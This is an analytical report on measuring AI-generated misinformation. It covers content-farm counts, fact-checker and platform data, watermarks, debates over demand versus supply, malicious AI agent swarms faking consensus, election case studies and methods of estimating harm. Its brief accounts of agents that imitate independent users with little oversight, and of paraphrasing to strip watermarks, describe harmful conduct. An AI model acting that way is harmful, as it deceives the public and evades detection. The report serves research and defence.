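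iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites* reported NewsGuard's first count, in spring 2023, as 49 sites in seven languages. By March 2026, the count was 3,006 sites in 16 languages. NewsGuard (2026) says that it had more than doubled in a year and that analysts were finding 300 to 500 new sites a month.

That pace must be recent, because even 300 new sites a month would add up to 3,600 in a year, more than the total. Part of the acceleration probably comes from better searching, which would find more sites even if nobody had created any new ones. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, analysts in 2023 searched for phrases that chatbots often produce, then checked the sites with a text classifier. That method finds only careless operators. NewsGuard now identifies likely sites with a detector from Pangram Labs, and its analysts remove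 the false positives.

The true number is certainly much higher. In *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, Jordaan (2026) reported that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach had found more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone. Manach began in early 2024, when Google Alerts kept pointing him to unfamiliar news sites whose journalists did not exist. Many of the sites' articles were translations or paraphrases of real reporting.

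Fewer than 300 operators run most of those 15,000 sites. An operator with 50 websites may use the same software to fill them all. The number of sites is a poor guide to the number of people involved and an even worse guide to the number of readers.

These counts also have no denominator, and a site does not have to publish anything false to be on NewsGuard's list. A paraphrase of an accurate Politico article is plagiarism, but its contents may be true. Some of the sites do spread falsehoods, including 358 that NewsGuard linked to Storm-1516, the Russian group behind the video about James Talarico. Another site, "News 24", invented a story that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of performer, though Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. But nobody has published the share of content-farm articles that are false, so the growth in sites doesn't show how much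 the number of false articles has grown.

### What fact-checkers find

Another approach is to count how often fact-checkers come across AI. The EU-funded European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) surveys its network of fact-checking organisations every month and has tracked AI-generated disinformation since March 2023. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October as information integrity crumbles* (2025) reported a record for October 2025, when AI featured in 210 of the network's 1,722 fact-checking articles (12%). Its *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) reported another record for December, when AI featured in 252 of 1,605 articles (16%).

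The share has not kept rising that fast. It was 15% in June 2026, fell in August, and returned to 15% in September (235 of 1,525 articles), according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026).

This series measures what fact-checkers choose to write about. They cannot check everything, so they tend to pick claims that are spreading widely and that they can settle with evidence. This makes them more likely to cover a fake video of a hurricane than a vague, machine-written comment about immigration, which meets neither condition even if there are thousands like it.

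A single story can also add several articles to the count. In October 2025, organisations in eight countries dealt with a false claim that Hamburg had banned music lessons in schools. If eight organisations debunk the same AI-generated video, the series may record eight cases. The set of organisations also changes, from 32 in October 2025 to 38 that December and 35 the following September, so small changes in the count mean little.

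The AI content that EDMO describes is nearly all images and video. Its September examples include fake footage of Ukrainians being forced into the army and a picture of Italy's prime minister wearing a Palestinian flag. A fact-checker who debunks a written claim usually has no reason to ask whether a model wrote it, and often can't find out. The 15% figure therefore probably excludes most machine-written text.

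### Notes on X

Users of X also check posts through a system called Community Notes. Anyone who joins can propose a note explaining why a post is misleading, and X shows the note publicly once enough raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Many notes mention that a picture or video came from AI, so researchers can count such posts without an AI detector.

Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, collected 82,076 misleading posts with helpful notes from January 2023 to January 2025. They used a language model to read the notes and found that 6,024 of the posts (7.3%) contained AI-generated content.

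Only 12.6% of those posts, about 760, had no picture, video or animation attached. The researchers' figures imply that roughly 23,700 of all the misleading posts had no attached media, so about 3% of the posts without media involved AI. Some of the 760 linked to AI-generated pictures or videos elsewhere, so the share of machine-written posts may be lower. But note writers rarely notice when a model has written a post, so the true share may be higher, perhaps by a lot.

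*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers only misleading posts with images or video, up to January 2026. AI-generated material accounted for 16.3% of the image cases and 12.8% of the video cases, and both figures were rising. Most of the rest were real pictures and videos with a false description, such as a photograph from another war. These made up 60.2% of the image cases and 75.6% of the video cases.

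The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures. The AI share in Drolsbach and colleagues' study rises from 7.3% to about 9% when counting only posts with images or only posts with video. The later study's extra year of data probably explains much of the remaining difference, because image and video generators became better and easier to get. The later study also includes posts whose notes never received enough support to appear publicly.

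Chrysidis and colleagues also tested how well automatic detectors recognise AI-generated images from these posts. One specialised detector, RINE, caught 75% of the images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025, while its false-positive rate stayed roughly the same. The share caught by Gemma 3, a general-purpose model that can analyse images, fell from 82% to 62%.

If text detectors are deteriorating in the same way, a researcher who keeps using the same one will underestimate the growth of machine-generated text. For example, suppose a detector with 99% specificity flags 3% of posts in both 2023 and 2026. If its sensitivity stayed at 80%, the true share of machine-generated posts stayed at 2.5%, but if its sensitivity fell to 40%, the share doubled to 5.1%. Researchers therefore need to retest detectors with each generation of models, using the kind of text the detectors will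 have to classify.

### What people see on the large platforms

All the figures so far count a post that nobody saw the same as one with a million views. The SIMODS project, led by the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback, weights posts by views instead. For its *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), the team searched six platforms for posts from October 2025 in French, Spanish, Polish and Slovak. The search terms covered the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. From 3.3 million results, the team drew 500 posts for each platform in each country, selecting posts with probability proportional to their views.

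Professional fact-checkers then judged whether each post was false or misleading and, if so, whether it contained AI-generated images or video. Multiplying the share of posts that were false or misleading by the share of those that contained AI-generated images or video gives AI-generated misinformation as a percentage of the posts on these topics.

| Platform | False or misleading posts | Share of those with AI images or video | AI misinformation as a share of posts |
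|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 24% | 6.0% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 19% | 2.3% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 7% | 1.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures in the last column do not apply to everything on a platform. The team deliberately chose topics that attract misinformation, and half of its search terms were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of false claims. It also left out entertainment, sport and other irrelevant posts, as well as abusive posts and posts that support a false story without stating anything false. Someone who mostly watches cooking videos will see much less misinformation than these figures suggest.

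The sample includes written posts, but the fact-checkers looked for AI only in images and video because machine-written text is hard to recognise by eye. The figures for X and Facebook, where people post more text, are therefore especially likely to be too low.

Fact-checkers can also miss machine-written scripts in videos. One YouTube video in the sample featured "Dr Isabela Navarro", an AI-generated doctor who claimed that honey raises testosterone. The fact-checkers counted it because of the fake doctor. A language model may well have written the script too, but they would have missed that if a real person had read it aloud.

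### Reconciling the figures

| Source | Denominator | Period | What the researchers could recognise | Machine-made share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macko and colleagues | Fact-checked social media posts | 2023 | Text | 1.85% flagged, about 1.6% after correction |
| Hanley and Durumeric | Articles on unreliable news sites | May 2023 | Text | 2.2% flagged, about 2% to 3% after correction |
| Drolsbach and colleagues | Misleading posts on X without attached media | January 2023 to January 2025 | Whatever note writers noticed | About 3% |
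| Drolsbach and colleagues | All misleading posts on X with helpful notes | January 2023 to January 2025 | Whatever note writers noticed | 7.3% |
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Misleading image and video posts on X | To January 2026 | Images and video | 16.3% and 12.8% |
| EDMO | European fact-checking articles | September 2026 | Mostly images and video | 15% |
| Science Feedback | Misleading TikTok posts, weighted by views | October 2025 | Images and video | 24% |
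| NewsGuard | None | March 2026 | Mostly text | 3,006 sites |

The estimates differ mostly because they cover different types of content. Researchers found 1% to 3% when they looked for machine-written text, and usually more than 10% when they looked for synthetic pictures and videos. Detectors set to avoid false alarms miss up to half of machine-written text, and people rarely notice it, while many fake images are still easy to spot. The difference therefore doesn't show that propagandists prefer AI images to AI text.

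The text studies end in 2023 or 2024, while the highest figures for images and video come from 2025 and 2026. The machine-written share of false text has probably risen since the text studies ended, because models have become cheaper and better and far more people use them, but these studies cannot show by how much. The 2% figure was measured in the first year or so of ChatGPT and is not a current estimate.

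Weighting by views also raises the AI share. Chrysidis and colleagues looked at the 1% of posts with the most likes, reposts and replies each month. AI-generated images were on average 1.56 times as common among these posts as among misleading image posts in general, and AI-generated videos 1.25 times as common. This helps explain why TikTok's view-weighted figure is so high, though TikTok, unlike X, is also almost entirely video.

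A sample of only AI-related falsehoods, such as the 112 items from Full Fact, cannot show what share of false content is machine-generated, because it leaves out human-made falsehoods.

### Watermarks and labels

Machine-written text would be easier to count if it carried a watermark. In one common design, a secret key randomly splits the possible next words into two halves each time the model picks one, and the model slightly favours the "green" half. Readers do not notice, since several words are usually suitable. Someone with the key can count the green words, which make up about 50% of what a person without the key writes and might make up 65% of a watermarked text.

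Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. In a text of 400 tokens, 65% is 260 green tokens, compared with 200 expected by chance. About one in a billion human texts would have that many. In a post of 40 tokens, 65% is 26 green tokens, compared with 20 expected by chance, and about 4% of human posts would have at least that many. A watermark can therefore identify an article with near certainty, but not a typical social media comment.

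A watermark could still help researchers estimate how many short posts were machine-written, without identifying which ones. Suppose 2% of 10,000 short posts carry the watermark. The share of green tokens in the whole collection would then be 50.3% instead of 50%. With 400,000 tokens, that difference is nearly four times the usual random variation. Researchers could also calculate the false-positive rate instead of measuring it on test texts that may not resemble the real posts. Real writing repeats words and phrases, so the calculation would be less precise in practice.

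An estimate based on watermarks would cover only text from models that add them, and only when users leave them in place. Having another model paraphrase or translate the text removes much of the watermark, and an operator who runs an open-weight model can generate text without one. A low count of watermarked posts would therefore be weak evidence that machine-written text was rare, especially among professional propagandists.

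Visible labels depend even more on cooperation. Science Feedback found them on only 16.5% of the AI-generated misinformation in its sample, so counting only the labelled posts would have underestimated the total by a factor of six. Science Feedback also gives figures of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube. These are probably each platform's contribution to the 16.5%, since they add up to almost exactly that. They can't be the labelling rates on each platform, because the overall rate can't be higher than the rate on every platform.

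Platforms' rules on labelling AI-generated content differ widely. TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-generated content and puts the label on the video itself. YouTube puts its notice in the description, and Meta's may be hidden in a menu. X and LinkedIn have no separate labelling policy. The platforms' rules mainly cover images, audio and video, so they do little to identify machine-generated text.

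The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form, with an exception for tools that only help with standard editing. Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, both duties would apply from 2 August 2026.

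Those duties fall on the companies that provide the systems and the organisations that use them. Science Feedback noted in March 2026 that no provision explicitly required platforms to label AI-generated content systematically, and called for a common standard. Even if AI companies complied fully, researchers would need access to the detection tools and to large samples of posts to improve their estimates using the marks. When the SIMODS team asked the six platforms for random samples of public posts, only LinkedIn, the platform with the least misinformation, supplied one.

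## Whether more false text misleads more people

The share of false text written by language models can grow without more people believing falsehoods. A model may write a rumour that a person would otherwise have written, or many rumours that nobody reads.

Suppose 5 of every 100 posts on a subject are false, and an operator adds 5 more false ones. If people picked posts at random, the false share of what they read would rise from 5% to 9.5%. If they read false posts only as often as they wanted to, that share would stay at 5%, and the new posts would only compete with the old false ones. Sceptics think real readers are much closer to choosing what they want than to picking at random.

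### The case that demand sets the limit

Simon, Altay and Mercier made this argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), in the year after ChatGPT's release. Simon and Altay extended it to elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument has four premises.

The first is that false content was already plentiful. It is usually free, while good reporting is often behind a paywall, and much false content goes unnoticed. A larger supply should therefore make a difference only if many people want falsehoods that they cannot find. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that few do, pointing out that conspiracy theories are easy to find online around the world but are more popular in more corrupt countries. This suggests that people's circumstances matter more than supply, but it is only a correlation and assumes that supply is similar everywhere.

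The second premise is that attention is scarce, so extra messages mostly compete with one another. In the largest test of volume that Simon and Altay cite, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months. The effect on voters was minimal. The experiment used campaign advertisements rather than false posts, but it shows how little repetition alone can achieve.

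Third, a small group of people who seek out false content accounts for most of the exposure to it. Allen and colleagues (2020) found that the average internet user consumes very little misinformation, and Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that a few very active users consume most of it. These users tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans. In a study by Guess and colleagues (2020), people who already disliked vaccines were much more likely to visit anti-vaccine websites. Most other people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets.

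If misinformation is that rare, a general improvement in writing tools should help accurate news more. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an earlier calculation, which two of them co-wrote, that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for misinformation to gain more reading overall. If 1% of what people read is false, a 1% rise in the reading of reliable news adds as many articles as a 99% rise in the reading of false news. If 5% is false, the ratio is 19, so the two examples roughly match the cited range. But the calculation compares only total reading, and an extra accurate article about the weather does not correct a false one about vaccines.

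The last premise is that quality never limited misinformation. Photoshop has long allowed people to make convincing fakes, yet many still just put a false caption on a real photograph. Simon and Altay argue that the source matters more than production quality. They say a poor phone video shared by the BBC has more impact than a polished one shared by an ordinary user. An unknown account that used a model to improve its text would still lack the BBC's reputation.

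The premise about exposure has the best direct evidence, but the studies behind it predate ChatGPT, and people now see more content picked by platform algorithms. Science Feedback found that a quarter of TikTok views on misinformation-prone topics went to false or misleading posts. That makes it hard to assume that only a determined minority sees such material, though it doesn't contradict the earlier studies. Simon and Altay themselves say that flooding is a concern when people are unsure whom to trust and "lack control over their information exposure".

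Concentration is also less reassuring if the false text is meant to stir people up. In the British petition experiments, the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed. More false text could therefore make a small group angrier or more active without misleading anyone new.

The supply of false text can still matter when attention is scarce. In Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer and whistleblower, says that someone can keep changing a post slightly until some versions get past moderation. Publishing many versions could also help an operator reach a large audience. If each version has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming popular, an operator who publishes 10 has a 1% chance of at least one success, and an operator who publishes 1,000 has a 63% chance. This calculation favors the operator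 because it assumes that versions succeed or fail independently, whereas a thousand posts from accounts without followers can all fail for the same reason.

### Places with few reliable sources

The sceptics' evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with competitive media, and Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that AI might do more damage elsewhere. In a language with few news sites, or a local election that no newspaper covers, false content may still be scarce and voters may have no trusted outlet. Critics who make this point reject the sceptics' assumptions that false content is already plentiful and that most people rely on mainstream news.

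Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, develop the argument for Mali and Ethiopia. In both countries, armed conflict and media restrictions make reliable information scarce, and fact-checkers under pressure may turn to less sensitive subjects. An estimated 36% of people in the Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Radio was the most widely used news source in the 38 African countries that the pollster Afrobarometer surveyed.

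Low internet use limits how many people an online campaign can reach directly. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues argue that it may limit the harm less, because the people who are online include journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders. A radio presenter may repeat a false claim to listeners who can't see the suspicious account it came from and may never see a correction posted online.

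The description of these media systems is based on observation, but the claim about what AI will do to them is a forecast, and the paper is by its own description a forward-looking risk analysis. Operators have tried to use AI in such places, as the radio station in the Central African Republic and the false Bengali stories in Bangladesh show, but nobody has measured whether more people there came to believe falsehoods.

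The data on language don't help much. Polish and French stood out in the study by Macko and colleagues, but both languages have plenty of news outlets. The researchers also calculated shares only for languages with at least 1,000 posts, which excludes the languages this argument is mainly about. Models may also write worse in those languages, which would hinder both propagandists and the people trying to detect them.

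Slovakia is the best-known election case. Two days before the 2023 parliamentary vote, a fake recording that seemed to show the pro-European candidate committing electoral fraud went viral, and the pro-Russian candidate won. The recording's effect is unclear. Nadal and Jančárik (2024), whom Simon and Altay quote, think public demand for the winner's message explains more of the result than the fake does. The fake was also audio, which provides a kind of evidence that a written rumour can't.

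Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have a stronger effect where little else is available, but they ask why it would do better there than other false content. One plausible answer is that AI content may face less competition from human writers in a small language, and a foreign operator who once had to find someone fluent in that language can now use a model. The sceptics' argument is weakest in this situation.

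### Accounts that imitate agreement

The other main reply is that a language model could make the same claim appear to come from many people. Someone who reads a claim from what seem to be 50 neighbours may take their agreement as evidence, even if none of them gives a good argument.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in 2026, they argue that such a swarm could enter many communities and create a false impression of majority agreement.

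Repeated endorsements can mislead a reader who wrongly assumes they are independent. A reader might start by giving a claim a 10% chance of being true and raise the odds by a fifth each time another person endorses it. After 20 endorsements, the reader would put the chance at 81%. If one operator controls all 20 accounts, their endorsements together deserve the weight of one, and the estimate should be only about 12%. Real people do not calculate like this, but any reader who gives some weight to the number of endorsements can make the same kind of mistake.

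If the swarm argument is right, extra posts would still matter once false content is plentiful, because each one makes the others more believable as well as competing for attention. Exposure would also spread beyond a fringe, since the agents would join ordinary groups instead of waiting for people to visit a website. Nor would the agents need an established reputation, because people may trust a crowd of apparent peers even if they have never heard of any of them.

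The experiment with 754 advertisements does not test this, because everyone could see that the messages were advertisements, so they could not have looked like a consensus among neighbours. Some of the sceptics' other evidence is more relevant. In one study they cite, Donald Trump's repetition of false statements raised belief in them among Republicans and lowered it among Democrats. In another, repetition did not raise belief when people distrusted the source. A swarm would have to win some trust before repeating a claim could make people believe it, and the repetition might make the claim less credible to people who see the accounts as belonging to the other side.

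The historical comparison also poses a problem for the swarm argument. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues concede that 1% of users saw 70% of what the Internet Research Agency posted on Twitter in 2016, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute part of this to human staff being expensive and slow. That may explain why the agency didn't post more or test more messages, but not why so few people saw what it did post. A swarm would have to reach the other 99% to do better. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest that agents could map social networks and tailor their approach to each community, but they don't suggest that anyone has done this successfully in practice.

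The argument is part observation and part forecast. People respond to what they think others believe, and cruder botnets already imitate popularity. The commercial operation that used Claude to decide when more than 100 personas should comment had some features of a swarm, though nobody knows whether it changed any opinions. The harms to democracy are forecasts, and Schroeder, Cha and colleagues say they depend on things such as how platforms rank posts. In October 2026, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect teams of people and models to come first.

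### The elections of 2024

Many commentators expected AI to disrupt the 2024 elections. Simon and Altay collected counts made during that year's campaigns by the Alan Turing Institute, Meta, the fact-checkers at Logically Facts, the News Literacy Project and several academic teams.

| Place | What the researchers or companies counted | How much involved AI |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Viral disinformation or deepfakes in the general election | 16 confirmed cases |
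| European Union and France | Viral disinformation or deepfakes in the two elections | 11 cases |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during elections | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts | 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |
| United States | Examples of election misinformation | About 6% |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Fact-checked content | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |

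The Turing Institute found no evidence that such material had meaningfully affected the British or European results, though it did find AI content that incited hatred against politicians. It reported counts without a total to compare them with. Meta gave a percentage, but it was reporting on its own platforms. The Indian figure, by Garimella and Chauchard, is more informative about reach because it is based on messages that had already spread widely.

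Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes that *WIRED* had collected. Half were not deceptive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. This supports the premise that quality was not the constraint. It is weaker evidence about effects, since a fake can mislead people even if it could have been made without AI.

Nearly all these counts concern images, audio and video, or falsehoods that someone recognised as artificial. For text, the best figure from that year is that detectors flagged 2.39% of American election posts on X just before the vote. American intelligence agencies, which had access to information on covert operations, said in September 2024 that AI was helping to improve and speed up parts of foreign influence campaigns but had not revolutionised them.

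The 2024 record supports the sceptics, because they made their case before the votes and the predicted flood did not appear. It is much weaker evidence about swarms, which nobody is known to have used. Simon and Altay themselves conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtler ones.

### The American midterms and the Brazilian runoff

The warnings returned before the US midterms on 3 November 2026, for example in The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). This time there was far more AI content, most of it published openly by campaigns. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that the Wesleyan Media Project identified 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth over $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The project thought its new figure was almost certainly too low.

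Xinhua described this as part of a flood of AI-driven disinformation, but the total covers political advertising in general, from misleading attacks to ads that may have deceived nobody. Some ads had clearly deceptive content, such as one showing the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed laughing at a card reading "Death to America". But a campaign that pays to broadcast a fabricated scene isn't using fake citizens to hide its role, and it buys an audience that covert operators usually lack.

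The covert material that drew most attention was also video. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026), relaying a *New York Times* report, describes apparently AI-generated clips that made false or unsubstantiated claims about Democratic Senate candidates. Some imitated the BBC or CNN. Graphika attributed the clips to Operation Overload, a Kremlin-linked network. They targeted candidates in nine states, but American officials called the campaign less extensive and less coordinated than some earlier Russian efforts. The false video about James Talarico, which came from a different Russian group, reached a large audience a month later.

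Neither the advertisements nor the foreign campaigns seem to have swayed the election result, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026), though experts told the broadcaster that both may have deepened divisions and distrust. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress and did better than the polls had predicted.

That victory does not prove that the Russian videos failed, because they could still have cost some Democrats votes in races they won anyway. Simon and Altay had suggested that AI persuasion on a mass scale would show up in discrepancies between polls and results. The 2026 results did differ from the polls, but in favour of the party the videos had attacked. Polls go wrong for many reasons, so a gap in either direction is weak evidence about the effect of AI.

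Rumours of election fraud, which spread largely as posts and commentary, are the best evidence from the midterms on supply and demand. Open Measures' *After the Vote* reports that thousands of accounts seized on power cuts and faulty machines at polling places, then on voting totals they considered implausible. People did not need a language model to invent these events. The rumours subsided considerably after President Trump told *The New York Times* that he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results. People could still produce fraud stories as easily as before, so demand for them had probably fallen.

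News From The States' *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results* (2026) reports that election officials and researchers were also watching to see what position Trump would take. But his influence is not the whole explanation, because when he later cast doubt on the voting machines, Open Measures did not see those posts catch on more widely. A clear defeat may have made the stories less appealing regardless of what he said.

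Many voters got machine-written text about the election from chatbots, without any propagandist being involved. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the election. A survey of voters cited by Xinhua implies that about two in five had received election details in an AI search summary, which people can see without asking for one.

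Most of what they read was probably accurate. Kevin Greene of Princeton found that chatbots and search summaries were right about 92% to 95% of the time on questions such as when, where and how to vote. If 8% of adults each asked one such question, 4 to 6 adults in every 1,000 would have received a wrong answer. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. This partly supports the argument about language, although Spanish is a major language and the wrong answers were errors rather than disinformation.

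EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) singles out a dispute over distribution in Brazil's presidential runoff. The Superior Electoral Court ordered Meta not to limit the reach of candidates' content without justification, and ruled that recommending candidates by algorithm was illegal. Meta blamed technical failures and denied political bias. The case doesn't measure how much machine-written text Brazilians saw, but it shows how much power a platform has over what voters see. Both sides of the argument need to take that power into account, because if algorithms decide much of what people read, demand doesn't come entirely from readers.

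### What would count against each side

The sceptics would be proved wrong if people outside the committed minority were seeing and believing more falsehoods because the supply had grown, or if machine-written stories filled a gap in coverage of a local election and a substantial number of voters believed them. More content farms or a higher share of machine-written text would not refute the sceptics, because they expect both. Nor would one viral fake, because human-made fakes go viral too.

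The swarm argument would be much weaker if investigators found a swarm that met all five conditions, but real users ignored it or noticed it without changing their view of what other people thought. Elections with no apparent swarm effects are only weak evidence against the argument so far, since swarms may not have been used in them. Such elections will be stronger evidence as agents become cheaper and operators have fewer reasons not to use them. Because Schroeder, Cha and colleagues give neither a date nor a size for the harms they expect, no single election can prove them wrong. The sceptics' position is also hard to disprove, since it is compatible with an effect too subtle to measure.

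## How the harm could be measured

The right measure of harm from language models is their marginal effect, which is what happened with the model minus what would have happened without it. Suppose an operation that uses a model convinces 1,000 people of a false story. If the same operators would have convinced 800 people with hired writers, the marginal effect is 200 people. If they could not have run the campaign without a model, it is 1,000. The marginal effect can also be negative, for example if the model leaves remarks about its instructions in the text and these help investigators expose the operation.

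Researchers can't observe what the operators would have done without the model, so they need a comparison to estimate it. The figures companies usually publish don't include one. The number of posts measures output, and an operator can publish ten times as many posts without convincing anyone new. View counts come closer to measuring harm, but they include people who scrolled past, already believed the claim or laughed at it. The number of takedowns, like the number of cases AI companies publish, depends partly on how hard investigators look.

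Wack and colleagues could compare DC Weekly before and after it adopted a language model, but even they measured persuasion only among survey participants, so nobody knows how many of the site's readers changed their minds.

### A shift too small to detect

Suppose a campaign reaches 2% of voters and raises support for its candidate among them by 3 percentage points. If half of that effect fades before election day, the candidate's overall support rises by 0.02 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.03 points, or three voters in 10,000.

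To detect this, researchers could compare a large group of voters in places where the campaign ran with a similar group in places where it did not. When about half of voters support the candidate, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 3.92 / d²,

where d is the difference to detect, written as a fraction. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d, which statisticians call its power. Because d is squared, a difference half as large takes four times as many people to detect.

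| Comparison | Difference in support (points) | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| All voters, with and without the campaign | 0.03 | 44 million |
| All voters, with the AI campaign and with a human-written one that works 80% as well | 0.006 | 1.1 billion |
| Only voters whom the campaign would reach, after half the effect has faded | 1.5 | 17,000 |
| Only voters whom the campaign would reach, immediately | 3 | 4,400 |

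If human writers could have achieved 80% of the shift, the marginal effect of AI is 0.006 points, and no country has enough voters to detect it. Far fewer voters are needed when the comparison includes only those the campaign would reach. Laboratory studies can measure persuasion with a few thousand people for the same reason, since everyone in the treatment group sees the message. In a comparison of all voters, 98% never see the campaign, and their votes only add noise.

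Researchers can remove some of the noise by asking people about their views beforehand. If the earlier answers explained three-quarters of the variation in votes, detecting the shift of 0.03 points would still take 11 million people per group, far more than any survey could reach.

A study of realistic size that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence against a shift this small. With 100,000 people per group, the 95% interval would extend about 0.44 points on either side of the estimate, roughly 15 times the shift in the example. Such a study could still rule out a shift of several points, which some warnings imply. A positive result could also mislead, because only an estimate of at least 0.44 points would be statistically significant. Any significant result in the right direction would therefore overstate the true effect by a factor of about 15 or more.

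A shift of 0.03 percentage points matters only in a very close race, such as Florida in 2000, where George W. Bush won the state, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost 6 million. A shift of that size would have been about 1,800 votes, and each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two. Even then, nobody could have proved that the campaign had decided the election, because anything else that moved a few hundred votes could have decided it too.

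### Rating potential harm

Effects on a whole electorate are hard to detect, so another approach is to judge false claims one at a time. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues did this for the 112 items from Full Fact, using a model that the lead author developed from 250 earlier examples of false information. The model defines harm as an objectively verifiable injury to the interests of a person, a group or society. A false belief alone does not count, nor does a moment of fear or anger.

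The fact-checkers asked four questions about each item, in order, and stopped at the first "no":

- Is the claim false in a way that matters? In 17 cases it was not. An AI-generated picture of Nicolás Maduro in American custody was fake, for example, but American forces really had detained him.
- Could acting on the claim have serious consequences? In 19 cases it could not, as with a picture of a sports car that had supposedly survived the Los Angeles fires.
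- Do enough people believe it? In 24 cases they did not. A video of a cruise ship dumping sewage had more than 1.8 million views, but the people who responded overwhelmingly recognised it as fake.
- Do the believers have the means and the motive to act on it? In six cases they did not. Many people believed a fake video of Hurricane Melissa, but most of them lived outside the storm's path.

That left 46 items with a substantive potential for specific harm and 66 with little or none. To be among the 46, an item also had to resemble false claims that earlier research had linked to similar harm.

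Audience size is a poor guide to harm. Of the 22 items with at least a million views, more than half were rated as having little or no potential for harm. A false claim can also do great damage by reaching one person. Few South Africans had heard of a biologist's theory that HIV does not cause AIDS, but President Thabo Mbeki had, and he changed the country's health policy because of it, with disastrous results.

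The 46 items had the potential to cause harm but did not necessarily cause any. One was a fake picture of Arsen Ostrovsky, a survivor of the Bondi Beach shooting, having fake blood applied to his face. People responded to it with antisemitic abuse and threats. The researchers judged that the picture could have triggered enough abuse to damage his health, but found no evidence that it had. They identified 78 potential consequences in all. Half of these would affect a large part of society, often through gradual changes in political attitudes, which are among the hardest effects to confirm.

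The third question is probably the least reliable, because the fact-checkers judged belief partly from what people wrote in response. Someone who believes a video may watch it without commenting, while a sceptic stops to call it fake. Doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison warned in 2025 that using the model involves complex judgements, which might vary between users. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a further review of the ratings.

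Fact-checkers do not choose a representative sample of claims, so the share of items with potential for harm (41%) cannot be generalized to all AI-generated falsehoods. Full Fact stated unequivocally that AI was involved in 33 of the 112 cases, and called it almost certain in another 13. Nearly all the items were images or videos, and only two featured text from a chatbot.

The study also cannot show the marginal effect of AI, because it has no comparison group of human-made falsehoods. Researchers could add one and have fact-checkers rate both kinds without knowing which was which. They could then track the claims for a year to see whether those with high ratings led to more documented harm. If the highly rated claims did not, the model would be measuring how worrying a claim looks instead of how dangerous it is.

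### Doubt, denial and alarm

Machine-written falsehoods can also do harm by making people doubt true information. In March 2026, after rumours that he had died, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video to prove he was alive. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher quoted in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), said that "the risk cuts both ways", citing Netanyahu's need to prove he was not AI-generated.

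Politicians who dismiss real evidence as fake can benefit from such doubt, an advantage called the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the report fake. One version stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and another blamed political opponents.

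Both versions of the false statement worked against written reports. In the first experiment, 44% of people opposed the politician when there was no response to the report, compared with 32% to 34% after the false statement. In a later experiment, the share who believed the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 36%. The statements mostly failed when people had seen the scandal on video, and they did not generally reduce trust in the media.

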